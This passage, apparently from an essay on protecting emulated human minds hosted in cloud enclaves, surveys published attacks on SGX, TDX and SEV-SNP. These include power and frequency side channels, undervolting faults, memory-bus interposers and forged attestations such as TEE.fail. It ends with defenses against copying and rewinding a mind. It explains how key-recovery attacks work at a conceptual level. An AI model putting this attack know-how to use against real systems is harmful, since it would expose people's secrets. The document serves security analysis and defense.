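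*PowerHooK* (Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, August 2026) matters more for current machines. The attack recovered bytes of AES keys from every version of SEV, including SEV-SNP. The host uses page faults to make the processor speculatively run the same stretch of the victim's code repeatedly, and measures the power each time. In one experimental setup, 1,320 samples were enough for the analysis, compared with two million for the faster of the AES attacks in *PLATYPUS*.

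AMD (2026) lists server chips up to its current fifth generation as affected. It regards PowerHooK as a new way to exploit known weaknesses and notes that SEV-SNP has an option to restrict or disable the hypervisor's access to the energy counters. A mind's trustee should insist that this option be enabled and that the attestation include evidence of it.

### Turning power into time

Blocking the counters does not hide the processor's speed. Modern processors run faster when they have power to spare and slow down when they reach a limit on power or heat. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that these adjustments depend on the data being processed. The researchers had a desktop processor repeat the same instructions on binary numbers containing 16, 32 or 48 ones. It switched between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz and spent more time at the lower speed when the number contained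 more ones. A slower clock makes a program take longer, so an outsider can learn about power use by timing the program's replies.

The team attacked two versions of SIKE, an encryption method then being considered as a defense against quantum computers. Both versions performed the same steps whatever the key. But a specially constructed message could make the calculation keep producing zeros, depending on one bit of the key. Processing thousands of zeros took less power, so the processor sped up and replied sooner. Over a network, the team recovered the full key from Cloudflare's version in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89. Both companies began rejecting such messages, which slowed decryption by 5% and 11% respectively.

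According to *Hertzbleed Attack*, the team's website, neither Intel nor AMD planned a microcode fix. Mathematicians later broke SIKE by other means, but in 2023 the Hertzbleed team's *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets* extended the attack to other encryption methods and to programs outside cryptography.

These experiments did not target enclaves, but they weaken the case for relying on fixed-pattern execution, since a program can take the same steps every time and still finish sooner for some data. A host would also have an advantage over a remote attacker because it could change the processor's power limit. Another team lowered this limit to a fraction of normal, forcing the processor to keep adjusting its speed, and extracted AES keys from the changes.

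### Lowering the voltage to cause errors

A processor needs enough voltage for its signals to settle before the next clock tick. If the voltage is slightly too low, the slowest circuits produce wrong answers while the rest keep working.

Many Intel processors let the operating system adjust their voltage. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues briefly lowered it by 0.1 to 0.26 volts while an SGX enclave was running. Additions were still correct, but some multiplications produced results with a flipped bit. The error occurred inside the processor, before the result went to memory, so SGX encrypted and protected the wrong answer like any other data.

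One such error can reveal an RSA key. The public key includes a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for p and for q, then combine the halves. A correct signature s of a message m satisfies s^e ≡ m (mod N), where e is public. If a fault spoils only the half for p, the faulty signature s′ is still correct for q. Then s′^e − m is a multiple of q but not of p, and

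gcd(s′^e − m, N) = q

A computer can find this greatest common divisor almost instantly, and q is enough to work out the private key. Murdock and colleagues also recovered AES keys and made bug-free enclave code access memory outside the enclave.

The Hacker News (2019) reported in December that Intel had issued updates that lock the voltage at its default setting. Intel also added the status of software voltage control to SGX's attestation process, so a trustee could reject a machine that still allows such control.

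These updates closed only the software route. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) examined motherboards on which the processor requests its voltage from a separate regulator chip. The chip cannot verify where a request came from, so they built a $30 device that connects to two wires and sends its own requests. The device worked on fully updated machines, and they used it to recover keys from SGX enclaves. They could also briefly delay writes to memory, a type of fault that nobody had reported from the software attack.

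Intel did not fix the problem, replying that SGX was not meant to resist "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware". Chen and colleagues pointed out that many researchers and companies had assumed it was. Microsoft, for example, advertised SGX in its cloud as protection against malicious insiders, who would include technicians able to open the servers.

Voltage tampering has also worked against AMD's secure processor, a small, separate processor inside the chip that manages the enclaves' keys and signs attestations. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin disturbed its voltage during startup, while it was checking whether AMD had approved its firmware. This defeated the check, and the secure processor ran firmware the researchers had written.

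Attackers who installed their own firmware could decrypt a guest's memory and extract the chip's signing secrets. With those secrets, they could forge attestations without touching the victim's machine. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server processors that then supported SEV. AMD could not fix chips already in use with an update because the vulnerable code was permanently built into them. Researchers have since extracted AMD's root secrets using software alone.

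### What a hosted mind could lose

Fine-grained power readings mainly threaten keys, because the attacks work best when the processor uses the same secret many times. In the realistic AES test, the enclave encrypted more than 4,000 terabytes under one key. Few customers would process that much data, but loading the 8,000-terabyte mind from the earlier estimates would involve about twice as much. The attack would be harder for the host than for the researchers, because a mind's data would not repeat the same block 16 million times for each reading, as the test did.

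Splitting the stored mind into a million pieces encrypted with unrelated keys would leave only about 8 gigabytes under each key. That would help against an attack like PLATYPUS, but it would help less against PowerHooK, which lets the host repeat the victim's code without waiting for more data.

A dishonest emulator could also leak a key deliberately by varying its power use. Lipp and colleagues sent data between two ordinary programs this way at 18.7 bits per second. At that speed, a 128-bit key would take about seven seconds to send.

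None of these experiments recovered anything like a thought. Coarse power readings might still show how active a mind was, and they are much harder to prevent. A host can meter a server's power cable or a whole rack, and no microcode patch changes those readings. Even Intel's filtered counters typically stay within about 2% of the unfiltered figures over one second.

Coarse signals can distinguish ordinary workloads. In the *Hertzbleed* experiments, a processor stayed at top speed for about 8 seconds when running a program that used both whole-number and fractional arithmetic, and for 10 seconds when running one that used only whole numbers. It seems safe to infer that a meter could track a mind's activity if the emulator updates connections only when neurons fire, because more firing means more work.

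Suppose each of the mind's 8,000 servers draws 300 watts with no neurons firing and 500 watts at the mind's usual level of activity. A 10% rise in activity would add 20 watts, or 4%. A meter with a 2% error might just detect that on one server. If the errors on different servers were independent, the error in the total would be only about 0.02%, and the host could track changes of less than 1% in overall activity from second to second.

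The host could probably tell when the mind was asleep and when it was working hard. It would have more trouble telling distress from excitement, since both might raise activity. The host could learn more by giving the mind known inputs, as it could with page faults. If each brain region had its own servers, the power meters would also show which regions were busy, somewhat like a brain scan that tracks blood flow.

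**An induced fault could change a mind that the host cannot read.** The experiments showed that a host can cause wrong multiplications in an enclave, but nobody has tested the effect on anything like a mind. An error in the last digits of one connection's strength would probably not matter, but a flipped bit in the exponent, which sets the number's scale, could turn a weak connection into an overwhelming one. If the enclave then saved the mind, the sealed copy would include the damage.

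A host that could not read the mind would have trouble choosing which memory to alter, so it would be more likely to injure the mind at random than to edit it deliberately. It could more easily target the emulator's public code, such as a check on whether to obey a command. The emulator could catch many faults by doing every calculation twice, which would double the computation. But in one of Murdock and colleagues' tests, the same multiplication was always wrong in the same way, so the second calculation should run on a different machine.

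### Defenses and their costs

Restricting access to the energy counters is the easiest defense, but data centers use those counters to manage power and heat. Adding noise to the readings keeps the counters available but makes them less accurate. Neither defense prevents an attacker from measuring power with an external meter.

Programmers can also protect keys by masking, which splits a secret into random parts and processes each separately, so that no single reading depends on the whole secret. Lipp and colleagues considered masking insufficient for SGX because a host that can repeat one instruction at will can measure each part in turn.

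Keeping the clock speed fixed prevents most Hertzbleed-type leaks. One desktop processor in the Hertzbleed tests sustained about 4 gigahertz under heavy load but had a base speed of 3 gigahertz, so fixing it at the base speed would reduce its performance by about a quarter. The host controls the clock settings, so the trustee would need a way to verify them.

The dummy calculations that could hide a mind's sleep could also hide its activity from outside meters by keeping the load constant. If the mind used 500 watts per server on average and 600 at its busiest, holding every server at 600 would use 20% more power, or an extra 800 kilowatts in total. The dummy work would have to closely offset changes in the mind's demand, because any mismatch would show up on the meter. To hide finer differences, *Hertzbleed* suggests running cryptographic code alongside a version with every bit inverted.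 Doing this for a whole mind would at least double the computation required.

A voltage regulator inside the processor package would remove the exposed wires that VoltPillager used, and it could block voltages low enough to cause errors. It would also take up space and add heat where the chip is hardest to cool.

Local energy storage could smooth the power draw that an external meter records. Hiding a 100-watt change that lasted an hour would take 0.1 kilowatt-hours of storage per server, or 800 kilowatt-hours for the whole mind. Longer changes would still show up at the meter, because all the energy eventually has to come from outside. The host could also open the case and measure the current between the battery and the processor, so the storage would have to be inside a housing that the host could not open undetected.

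## Controlling physical access to the memory

A host that opens a server's case can also attach an interposer to the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and the memory chips. The enclave's data is encrypted when it crosses the bus, but today's server enclaves use weaker protection than Intel's first enclaves did.

### What server enclaves gave up

The original SGX encrypted a small region of memory, stored a code to detect any change to the data, and kept counters to detect whether someone had put back an old copy. To protect the counters, SGX arranged them in a tree in which each level protected the one below, and it kept the top level inside the processor. As a result, nobody could alter the enclave's memory (integrity) or replace it with an old version (freshness) without being detected.

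The tree did not scale well. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021, that each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight but adds another memory access. By then customers wanted to put whole applications in enclaves. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to one terabyte. That roughly 2,000-fold increase would have taken four more levels.

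Intel dropped the tree instead. Server versions of SGX, and later TDX, use AES-XTS, a standard encryption method that needs no counters and adds only a small delay to each memory access. This let Intel protect 512 gigabytes per processor.

Intel added two checks to keep the host's software from exploiting the change. A spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory marks data that belongs to an enclave, and ordinary software that reads marked data gets a fixed value instead. Firmware also checks at startup that no two addresses map to the same memory location, because a second address could bypass the enclave's access controls. Neither check was meant to stop someone with hardware tools. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that a physical attacker could alter the new enclaves' memory or restore old data. They said the encryption would keep data secret only from an attacker who saw the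 ciphertext once, not from one who watched it change.

A large mind would be hard to run without the extra memory. With 512 megabytes per machine, the emulation from the earlier estimates would need about 16 million machines instead of 8,000.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals data

AMD's enclaves encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Simplified, a block P at address a becomes

C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

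where E is encryption with the guest's secret key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and T(a) is a value that depends on the address. Because of T(a), the same data looks different in different places. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext for as long as the key lasts. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption, and AES-XTS has the same property.

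Suppose an emulator uses one block to record whether a certain neuron fired in the latest step, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The ciphertexts in this example are invented.

| Step | Stored value | Ciphertext the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8e2a… |
| 2 | 0 | 8e2a… |
| 3 | 1 | 57c1… |
| 4 | 0 | 8e2a… |

The observer sees only two ciphertexts. Most neurons are silent in most steps, so the more common one must mean 0. The observer now knows what both ciphertexts mean and can read that block from then on without learning the key.

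Dictionaries work only when a block has few likely values. A block containing two 8-byte connection strengths could have any of 2^128 values, too many to list. The observer could still see whether the block had changed, and therefore whether the mind had altered either connection. The number of possible values also depends on how the data is arranged. AMD (2022) warned developers that an 8-byte secret split across two blocks could leave a single byte in one of them, with only 256 possible values.

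### When the host's software can read the ciphertext

Until recently, a host needed no special equipment to build a dictionary on AMD's machines, because the hypervisor could read a guest's encrypted memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this access in *CIPHERLEAKS* to steal private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. They watched the memory where the processor saves a guest's registers when the guest pauses. According to the attack's website, *What is CIPHERLEAKs?*, one attack needed a dictionary of only two values, 0 and 1, and another needed the values from 0 to 31. Both recovered their secrets with 100% accuracy.

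OpenSSL's code used fixed-pattern execution, which hides a program's timing and the addresses it uses but not whether the stored values change. AMD gives the example of a routine that swaps two numbers only if a bit of the key is 1. The routine writes both numbers back in either case, but their ciphertexts change only if the bit is 1. An emulator that accessed every connection at every step to hide which neurons had fired would still reveal which connections it had changed.

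AMD introduced an option that scrambles the saved registers differently at each pause. Li, Wilke and colleagues then showed in *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP* that the problem extended to any page of memory, including the operating system's records and the working memory of ordinary programs.

Ciphertext patterns can also expose neural networks. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used them to generate working weights for networks hidden in enclaves, with test accuracies between 77% and 97%. A related attack, CipherSteal, recovered a network's inputs, which for a hosted mind might be what it saw and heard. The weights from HyperTheft perform similarly to the originals but are not an exact copy, so this method probably could not duplicate a person. But Yuan and colleagues say these weights can also help an attacker extract training data, and the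 equivalent for a mind would be its past experiences.

AMD responded with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of its Zen 5 processors that stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory. AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin recommends it against this kind of leak. A trustee choosing an AMD machine should insist on a processor with this feature and proof that the host has turned it on. On Intel's server chips, the bit that marks enclave data already blocks such reads. A device on the memory bus gets around both defenses because the ciphertext still travels between the processor and the memory.

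Software can protect some data by changing it before every write. AMD suggests storing 8 bytes of data beside 8 random bytes, so that the whole block encrypts differently each time. Intel (2026) notes that adding randomness only once is not enough, because the observer can build a new dictionary for the altered data. Padding the entire emulation would double its size to 16,000 terabytes. Padding only keys and small values that change often, such as the records of which neurons fired, would take less memory.

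### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

Every memory module has a small chip that stores the module's size, which the processor reads at startup. BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, changes the stored size to twice the real one. The processor then has two addresses for each location in the module. The enclave's protections cover only one of them, so the host can use the other to reach the enclave's memory.

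SecurityWeek reported that the attackers could alter encrypted data, restore old data and change AMD's table of memory-page owners. They also defeated SEV-SNP's attestation. A trustee could therefore have checked a guest's attestation correctly and still sent the mind to a guest that the host had altered.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity and notes that a host with administrator access might not need to touch the machine if the memory module's chip lacks proper write protection. AMD issued firmware that checks the module's reported size at startup. Intel's server enclaves already had such a check. According to the researchers' website, *Rogue Memory*, the integrity and freshness checks in the original SGX would have stopped almost all of the attack.

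Battering RAM (2025) evaded the startup checks with an interposer that passes signals through unchanged while the machine starts, then redirects some addresses to other parts of memory. Johnson and colleagues had written that they could add no hardware that would detect duplicate addresses in SGX's protected region while the machine was running. Server SGX also encrypts every enclave's memory with the same key. The attackers could therefore run their own enclave, redirect its reads to a victim's memory and have the processor decrypt the data.

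KU Leuven, where part of the team worked, said that maintenance staff or a state surveillance agency could get the access needed and leave no trace.

WireTap, published at about the same time, only reads traffic on the bus. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue connected an interposer to a logic analyzer, an instrument that records digital signals. The researchers had to slow the memory to 1,333 million transfers per second so that the analyzer could keep up, according to Keysight (2025), which makes such instruments. They then used a dictionary of ciphertexts to recover an SGX attestation key.

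Both 2025 attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. Within weeks, TEE.fail showed that DDR5, its faster successor, could also be tapped cheaply. Many people could reasonably have hoped that this would be too difficult.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the attackers got | Source for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4, with tools for DDR5 | Under $10 | One-time access to a memory module, and control of the host's software | False attestation on SEV-SNP | SecurityWeek |
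| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Interposer in the server, and control of the host's software | Contents of SGX enclaves, false attestation on SEV-SNP | KU Leuven |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Interposer and analyzer, slowed memory, and control of the host's software | SGX attestation key | Keysight |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The same as WireTap | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, signing keys from an SEV-SNP guest | Chuang and colleagues |

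### TEE.fail, from the bus to forged attestations

Chuang and colleagues showed in October 2025 that hobbyists could tap DDR5 memory. They built their interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and secondhand parts. Earlier research had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. According to Safeheron, a digital-asset security company, the team lowered the memory's clock speed so they could use an old, cheap analyzer.

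The interposer could record only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 channels of DDR5 to enable SGX or TDX. The team worked out how the processor divides addresses among the channels, then changed the host's operating system to place the target data on the channel they were recording. They also kept clearing that data from the processor's caches, because cached data doesn't cross the bus. They used page faults to control the enclave's progress and start the recording at the right moment.

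Their target on Intel's machines was the enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys. It makes signatures with ECDSA, a common method that needs a new secret number k each time. The enclave first prepares a table of intermediate results. It then takes a few bits of k at a time and looks up the corresponding entry. The team matched the ciphertext of each result to an entry in their dictionary, which revealed those bits. One signature was enough to recover k, and with it the private key:

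d = (s · k − h) / r (mod n)

Here, d is the private key, r and s are the two parts of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. Anyone who sees the signature and message needs only k to complete the calculation.

With this key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for SGX or TDX enclaves that did not exist. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a trustee who required the latest patches would still have accepted the forged reports.

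On AMD's Zen 5 machines, the team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside an SEV-SNP guest, even with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. These were the guest's own keys, not the key AMD's chip uses to sign attestations. An attacker could still use this method to steal the keys to a mind's accounts or stored memories, since those keys also pass through the guest's memory.

Forged processor attestations also compromised GPUs. A GPU in Nvidia's confidential mode produces its own attestation, but a customer also needs to know that the GPU is connected to the enclave that will receive the data. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX guests. They forged the TDX report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. A service for interactive programming and an interface to a language model both passed Nvidia's attestation while running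 without any enclave protection.

A trustee who checked both reports in such a system could therefore send a mind to an ordinary computer, where the host could copy it with standard tools. The host would not have to break the GPU's encryption or keep an interposer attached.

Protecting Intel's own enclaves would not be enough either. Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts in SGX, shares one master key among all the machines that validate its transactions. The team tapped one machine, took a private key from Secret's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. If the emulation's 8,000 machines shared one storage key, the host would need to tap only one of them to get it.

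Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the encryption in existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, and that software defenses would probably be expensive. Interposers have kept improving since then. DDRop, which The Hacker News says costs under $200 to build, exploits the lack of freshness in all three server technologies.

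### Watching a mind from the memory bus

An interposer can reveal a mind's activity even without a dictionary, because memory addresses cross the bus unencrypted. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Someone recording the addresses can see an enclave's access pattern without causing page faults.

A bus recording could thus show which neurons fired in the emulation that updates only active neurons, without the sevenfold slowdown estimated for page faults. Each machine holds a terabyte of connections, far more than fits in its caches, so most accesses would reach the bus. Servers usually spread neighboring data across their memory channels. Since each neuron's connections occupy about 80,000 bytes, almost every neuron would probably have some data on any one channel. One interposer per machine might therefore be enough.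 At $1,000 each, interposers for all 8,000 machines would cost $8 million.

The mind's trustee could measure memory speed from inside the enclave, so slower memory could reveal that the host is spying. But the slowdown could also have an innocent cause, such as badly configured memory, and a host willing to pay for a faster analyzer might avoid it.

A dictionary could also reveal small values, such as whether a neuron fired or whether the mind had set some internal flag. It would help little in copying the structure, because the connection strengths have too many possible values.

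Oblivious RAM would hide the pattern of addresses and weaken the dictionary, because it encrypts data afresh each time it writes data back. However, the emulator would still have to keep decrypted values and keys from leaking while it worked on them.

New hardware could remove the dictionary with much less slowdown. *Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels* (Peters, Alich and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a small random number or counter with each piece of data, in the space that servers set aside for error correction. Including that number in the encryption makes repeated data look different. The paper estimates that a design that also checks integrity would slow programs by about 2%. The scheme would not hide addresses, and it would have to be built into new chips.

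Memory inside the processor package would leave no exposed bus to tap, but it limits how much memory a machine can have. High-end GPUs already place their main memory there. Holding the emulation would take 100,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, a common size.

### Whether guards can fill the gap

Intel still held that physical attacks were out of scope after TEE.fail. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix, both in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to the Battering RAM team, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

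The companies had not hidden this limit. Johnson and colleagues described the weakness of Intel's encryption in 2021, and AMD's 2022 guidance listed someone monitoring the memory bus as a possible attacker. Vendors can fairly argue that no affordable chip will resist every tool its owner might use. But the original SGX protected its memory against tampering and replay on the bus, so at least part of this protection was possible, though it reduced speed and usable memory.

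Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the machine's operator. Intel says that TDX protects a guest from the "cloud administrator," which is accurate only if the administrator can't open the server.

Cloud companies can reply that their data centers provide the missing protection through guards, cameras, locked racks and entry records. TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system, so a company can reduce the risk by never giving any one employee access to both the hardware and the software. A dishonest technician might not know which of thousands of servers held the mind. Restarting a server with slower memory should also attract attention.

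Controlling physical access works well for a bank that trusts its cloud company and worries about a rogue employee, but not for a mind that fears the company itself. The company employs the guards, keeps the records and can order one employee to fit the device while another changes the software. It would still have some reason to hold back, because an employee might reveal the attack and a scandal could ruin the business, but the mind would be relying on these pressures and not on the enclave.

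Guards also cannot stop someone from using a key stolen elsewhere. A host could buy a secondhand server of the right type, extract its attestation key in a private workshop, and use the key to vouch for fake enclaves in a well-guarded data center without tampering with any of the machines there.

A trustee could reduce the host's power by owning the servers and keeping them in a locked room under the trustee's control. The host would then supply only electricity, cooling and a network connection. This would cost more than renting ordinary cloud machines, and the mind would have to trust the people with keys to the room.

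### Proving where a machine is

After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking the location of an enclave's hardware as well as the validity of its attestation. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions of this approach and cite Proof of Cloud, one of the efforts behind it. One version checks that a machine is in a secure cloud data center. The stricter one accepts only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in secure places.

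The stricter version works because each processor, or each group of processors in one server, has its own certified identity. Before releasing a secret, a trustee compares the identity in the attestation with a list of approved machines. A report forged with a key from a secondhand server would fail because that server would not be on the list. But if someone extracted an approved machine's key, reports forged with that key would still pass.

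The list is only as reliable as the people who compile it, who must match each identity to a physical machine by visiting the data center or accepting the cloud company's word. The company could later move the machine to a workshop or bring an interposer to it. Schneier quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. Even if that leaves out the preparation, a monthly inspector would need cameras or tamper-evident seals to know what had happened between visits.

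Signal delays cannot establish that a machine is physically secure. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from within 100 kilometers. Confirming that a machine is within 100 meters would require a round trip of one microsecond, and an enclave usually takes longer than that to sign its reply. Even a perfect measurement of distance would not show whether someone had opened the case.

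These checks help a blockchain project that would otherwise accept machines in strangers' homes, because they replace an unknown operator with a company that has guards and a reputation to lose. But if a mind fears its cloud company, a certificate showing that the machine is in that company's data center only confirms that the company has physical control. The mind would need a list containing only sites that the company does not control, drawn up by inspectors who do not depend on the company for access or pay.

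## Preventing copying and rewinding

Even if a host could never read a mind's memory, it could still choose how many times the mind runs. The encrypted file that stores the mind is on the host's disks, and the host can copy that file without a key. It could start two copies of the mind from the same file, or rewind the mind by returning it to an earlier saved state and running it again, possibly with different inputs.

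### Asking until the mind gives in

Suppose a mind guards a secret so well that it discloses it in only one conversation in a thousand. The host saves the mind, questions it, and restores the saved state if it gives nothing away. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in n conversations is

1 − 0.999^n

The host has an even chance after 693 conversations, a 63% chance after 1,000, and a 99.3% chance after 5,000. The mind remembers at most one of these conversations, so it cannot notice the interrogation or grow more careful.

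Real conversations would not be independent of one another. A mind with a firm rule against discussing the subject might refuse for the same reason every time. But the host remembers every attempt and can build on whatever came closest to working.

The host would pay a noticeable electricity bill to run a large mind. The 8,000 servers in the earlier estimates draw about 4 megawatts, so a ten-minute conversation at human speed would use about $67 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A thousand conversations would cost $67,000, and 5,000 would cost $333,000 and take 35 days on one set of servers. These costs might deter a curious host but not one looking for a valuable secret.

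Rewinding also defeats any precaution that relies on the mind's memory, such as refusing to talk to someone who has asked too many suspicious questions. Ordinary software has the same problem. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a password manager that limits how often someone can guess. If the host can restore its state from before the guesses, the limit never takes effect. A four-digit code with three guesses allowed would be guessed after at most 3,334 restorations.

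### A home that nobody can open

In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to protect a mind even from someone who has its complete program. The mind would live in a simulated home where it controls its surroundings, chooses which messages to hear, and can pause itself for as long as it likes. The proposal is to obfuscate the mind and home together as a single program and, ideally, destroy every unprotected copy.

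Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but reveals as little as possible about how it works. Formally, if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell in a practical amount of time which one an obfuscated version came from.

This kind of obfuscation applies to a fixed calculation, while a mind runs indefinitely. Christiano therefore obfuscates only a controller, which advances the mind one step at a time. If S is the mind's state and C is the calculation for one step, then

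(next S, output) = C(S, input)

Between steps, the host stores the state S encrypted. The controller holds a secret key. At each step, the controller checks its own signature on the stored state, decrypts the state, applies C to it and the new input, then encrypts and signs the result. The host sees only the output and another encrypted state. It cannot change the mind's memories, because the controller would reject a state with an invalid signature.

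Obfuscation is extremely slow, so Christiano considers ways to do most of the computation outside the obfuscated part. This computation could use fully homomorphic encryption, with the controller checking and decrypting the results. Alternatively, an ordinary computer could run the computation and prove to the controller that the result is correct. He guesses that the proof might slow the computation by a factor closer to 2 than 100, and that hiding the brain's state from that computer might slow it by another factor of 2. The table converts his estimates into the time a mind would need to live through one day, assuming it would run at human speed without protection.

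| Design | Christiano's estimate of the slowdown | Time to live one day |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscate the whole mind | About 10 billion times | 27 million years |
| Homomorphic encryption with an obfuscated controller | 100 to 1,000 times | 3 months to 3 years |
| Best techniques combined, if research goes well | 2 times | 2 days |
| Best techniques combined, if it goes badly | 10,000 times | 27 years |

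The last two rows are far apart because Christiano expects that some digital people will eventually be able to afford the protection, but that most will never receive it.

Even then, the home would have weaknesses. Someone might break the cryptography, find a flaw in the home's software by trying trillions of malicious inputs, or persuade the mind to hand over its own program. No program on an ordinary computer can prevent rewinding by itself, because the host can copy its entire state, and a restored program has no internal evidence that it has already run past that point. Christiano imagines an attacker who tries a billion inputs on one snapshot until the mind lets its guard down once. A mind in such a home would escape the worst abuses but could not trust basic facts about its reality.

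### Counting every input

To prevent rewinding, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant device that the mind trusts. The device needs only a secret signing key and a counter.

1. The device's counter is at 41. The home has the device's public key, and its state records that it expects input number 41.
2. The host submits a question. The device signs the question together with the number 41 and raises its counter to 42.
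3. The home checks the signature and the number, lets the mind hear the question, and returns the answer. Its new state expects input 42.
4. The host doesn't like the answer, so it restores the state from before the question. The restored home expects input 41 again.
5. The host submits a different question. The device signs it with the number 42, and the restored home rejects it.

The only signed input numbered 41 is the original question. The host can give it to the restored mind again, but will get the same answer, provided that every random choice the mind makes comes from its saved state. After a power failure, an honest host can also load the last saved state and replay the signed inputs to bring the mind back to exactly where it was.

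The device does not stop the host from repeating a conversation exactly. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that running a conscious program twice produces twice the experience, a cruel host could make the mind relive the same bad hour over and over. In an enclave, exact repetition would also let the host average many noisy side-channel readings of a single thought.

A mind could still copy itself deliberately. It would need the public key of a second device, which it would use to set up the copy with its own counter. The manufacturer could sign the public keys of all its devices so that the mind could tell a real device from a host's imitation.

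A trusted person or company elsewhere could keep the counter instead, but every new input would have to make a round trip to them. If they were 1,000 kilometers away, the round trip would take at least 10 milliseconds. A mind running at human speed would hardly notice, but one running a thousand times faster would wait ten subjective seconds for each input.

### Devices that reveal one secret of two

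Christiano also describes a version with simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. The secrets are a trusted manufacturer's signatures on the device's serial number, one marked 0 and the other marked 1.

Before each step, the mind has a list of 100 devices, each of which holds two secrets and will reveal only one. The host submits an input along with the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step. The home hashes all of this into a string of 100 bits, and for each bit the host must provide the matching secret from the corresponding device. A different input would give a different string, so a host that rewound the mind to try one would need both secrets from at least one device.

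At one input per second, a mind would use up 8.64 million of these devices a day, so it would have to collect its inputs into larger batches. A 100-bit string is also too short to stop a determined host. The host chooses both inputs, so it can search for two that produce the same string. That would take about 2^50 attempts, or 10^15, which ordinary computers can manage. Using 256 devices per step would make the search impractical.

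A third version replaces the trusted devices with a small quantum computer, relying on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Christiano gave this idea at least an 85% chance of working but said it needed new analysis.

### What sealing leaves out

Commercial enclaves provide no equivalent of Christiano's counter by default. When an SGX enclave opens a sealed file, it can verify that an enclave with the right identity wrote the file on that chip, but not that the file is the latest version. A protected virtual machine with an encrypted disk has a similar problem, because an old copy of the disk decrypts just as the current one does.

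The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the file. When it restarts, it rejects any file whose value doesn't match the counter. Briongos and colleagues report that SGX has no such hardware counters in the cloud, where a hosted mind would most likely need them.

Even with a counter, the host may be able to rewind a mind to its last save. Suppose a mind saves its state at noon. The host questions it until 12:50 and then cuts the power. The noon file is still the latest, so the enclave accepts it, and the host can question the mind again from noon as often as it likes.

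The enclave could close this gap by raising the counter and saving a new file every time it starts. But if the power failed between those two actions, no file would match the counter and the mind could not restart without outside help. Christiano's method avoids this tradeoff because it counts inputs instead of saved files. However, it requires the mind to run identically each time, which would take careful engineering on 8,000 servers because messages arriving in a different order can change a calculation's result.

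If enclaves lack local counters, they can keep counters for one another on several machines. In ROTE, a well-known scheme of this kind, an enclave that saves its state waits for the others to record the new number, and after a restart it retrieves the current number from them. The host would have to defeat the group as well as the mind's own machine. But a host that owns all the machines may be able to reset them together, so some should belong to other companies, although this makes each save slower. Briongos and colleagues also point out that a trusted administrator has to set up the group.

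*Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud* describes ReplicaTEE, a service that supplies enclaves with their secrets and tracks how many are running. It stores its records across several machines and limits forking as long as attackers control fewer than a set number of them. Such a service could refuse to release a mind's storage key while another copy of that mind was running.

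People who talk to the mind could also help detect rewinding. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin et al., 2017) proposes that an enclave's clients work together to detect a host that has restored an old state or split the enclave into diverging copies. Similarly, each of the mind's friends could record the number of their last conversation with it and ask the mind to confirm that number. This would expose a host that restored the mind to an old state and let its friends talk to it again, but not a host that questioned a rewound copy in private and then deleted it.

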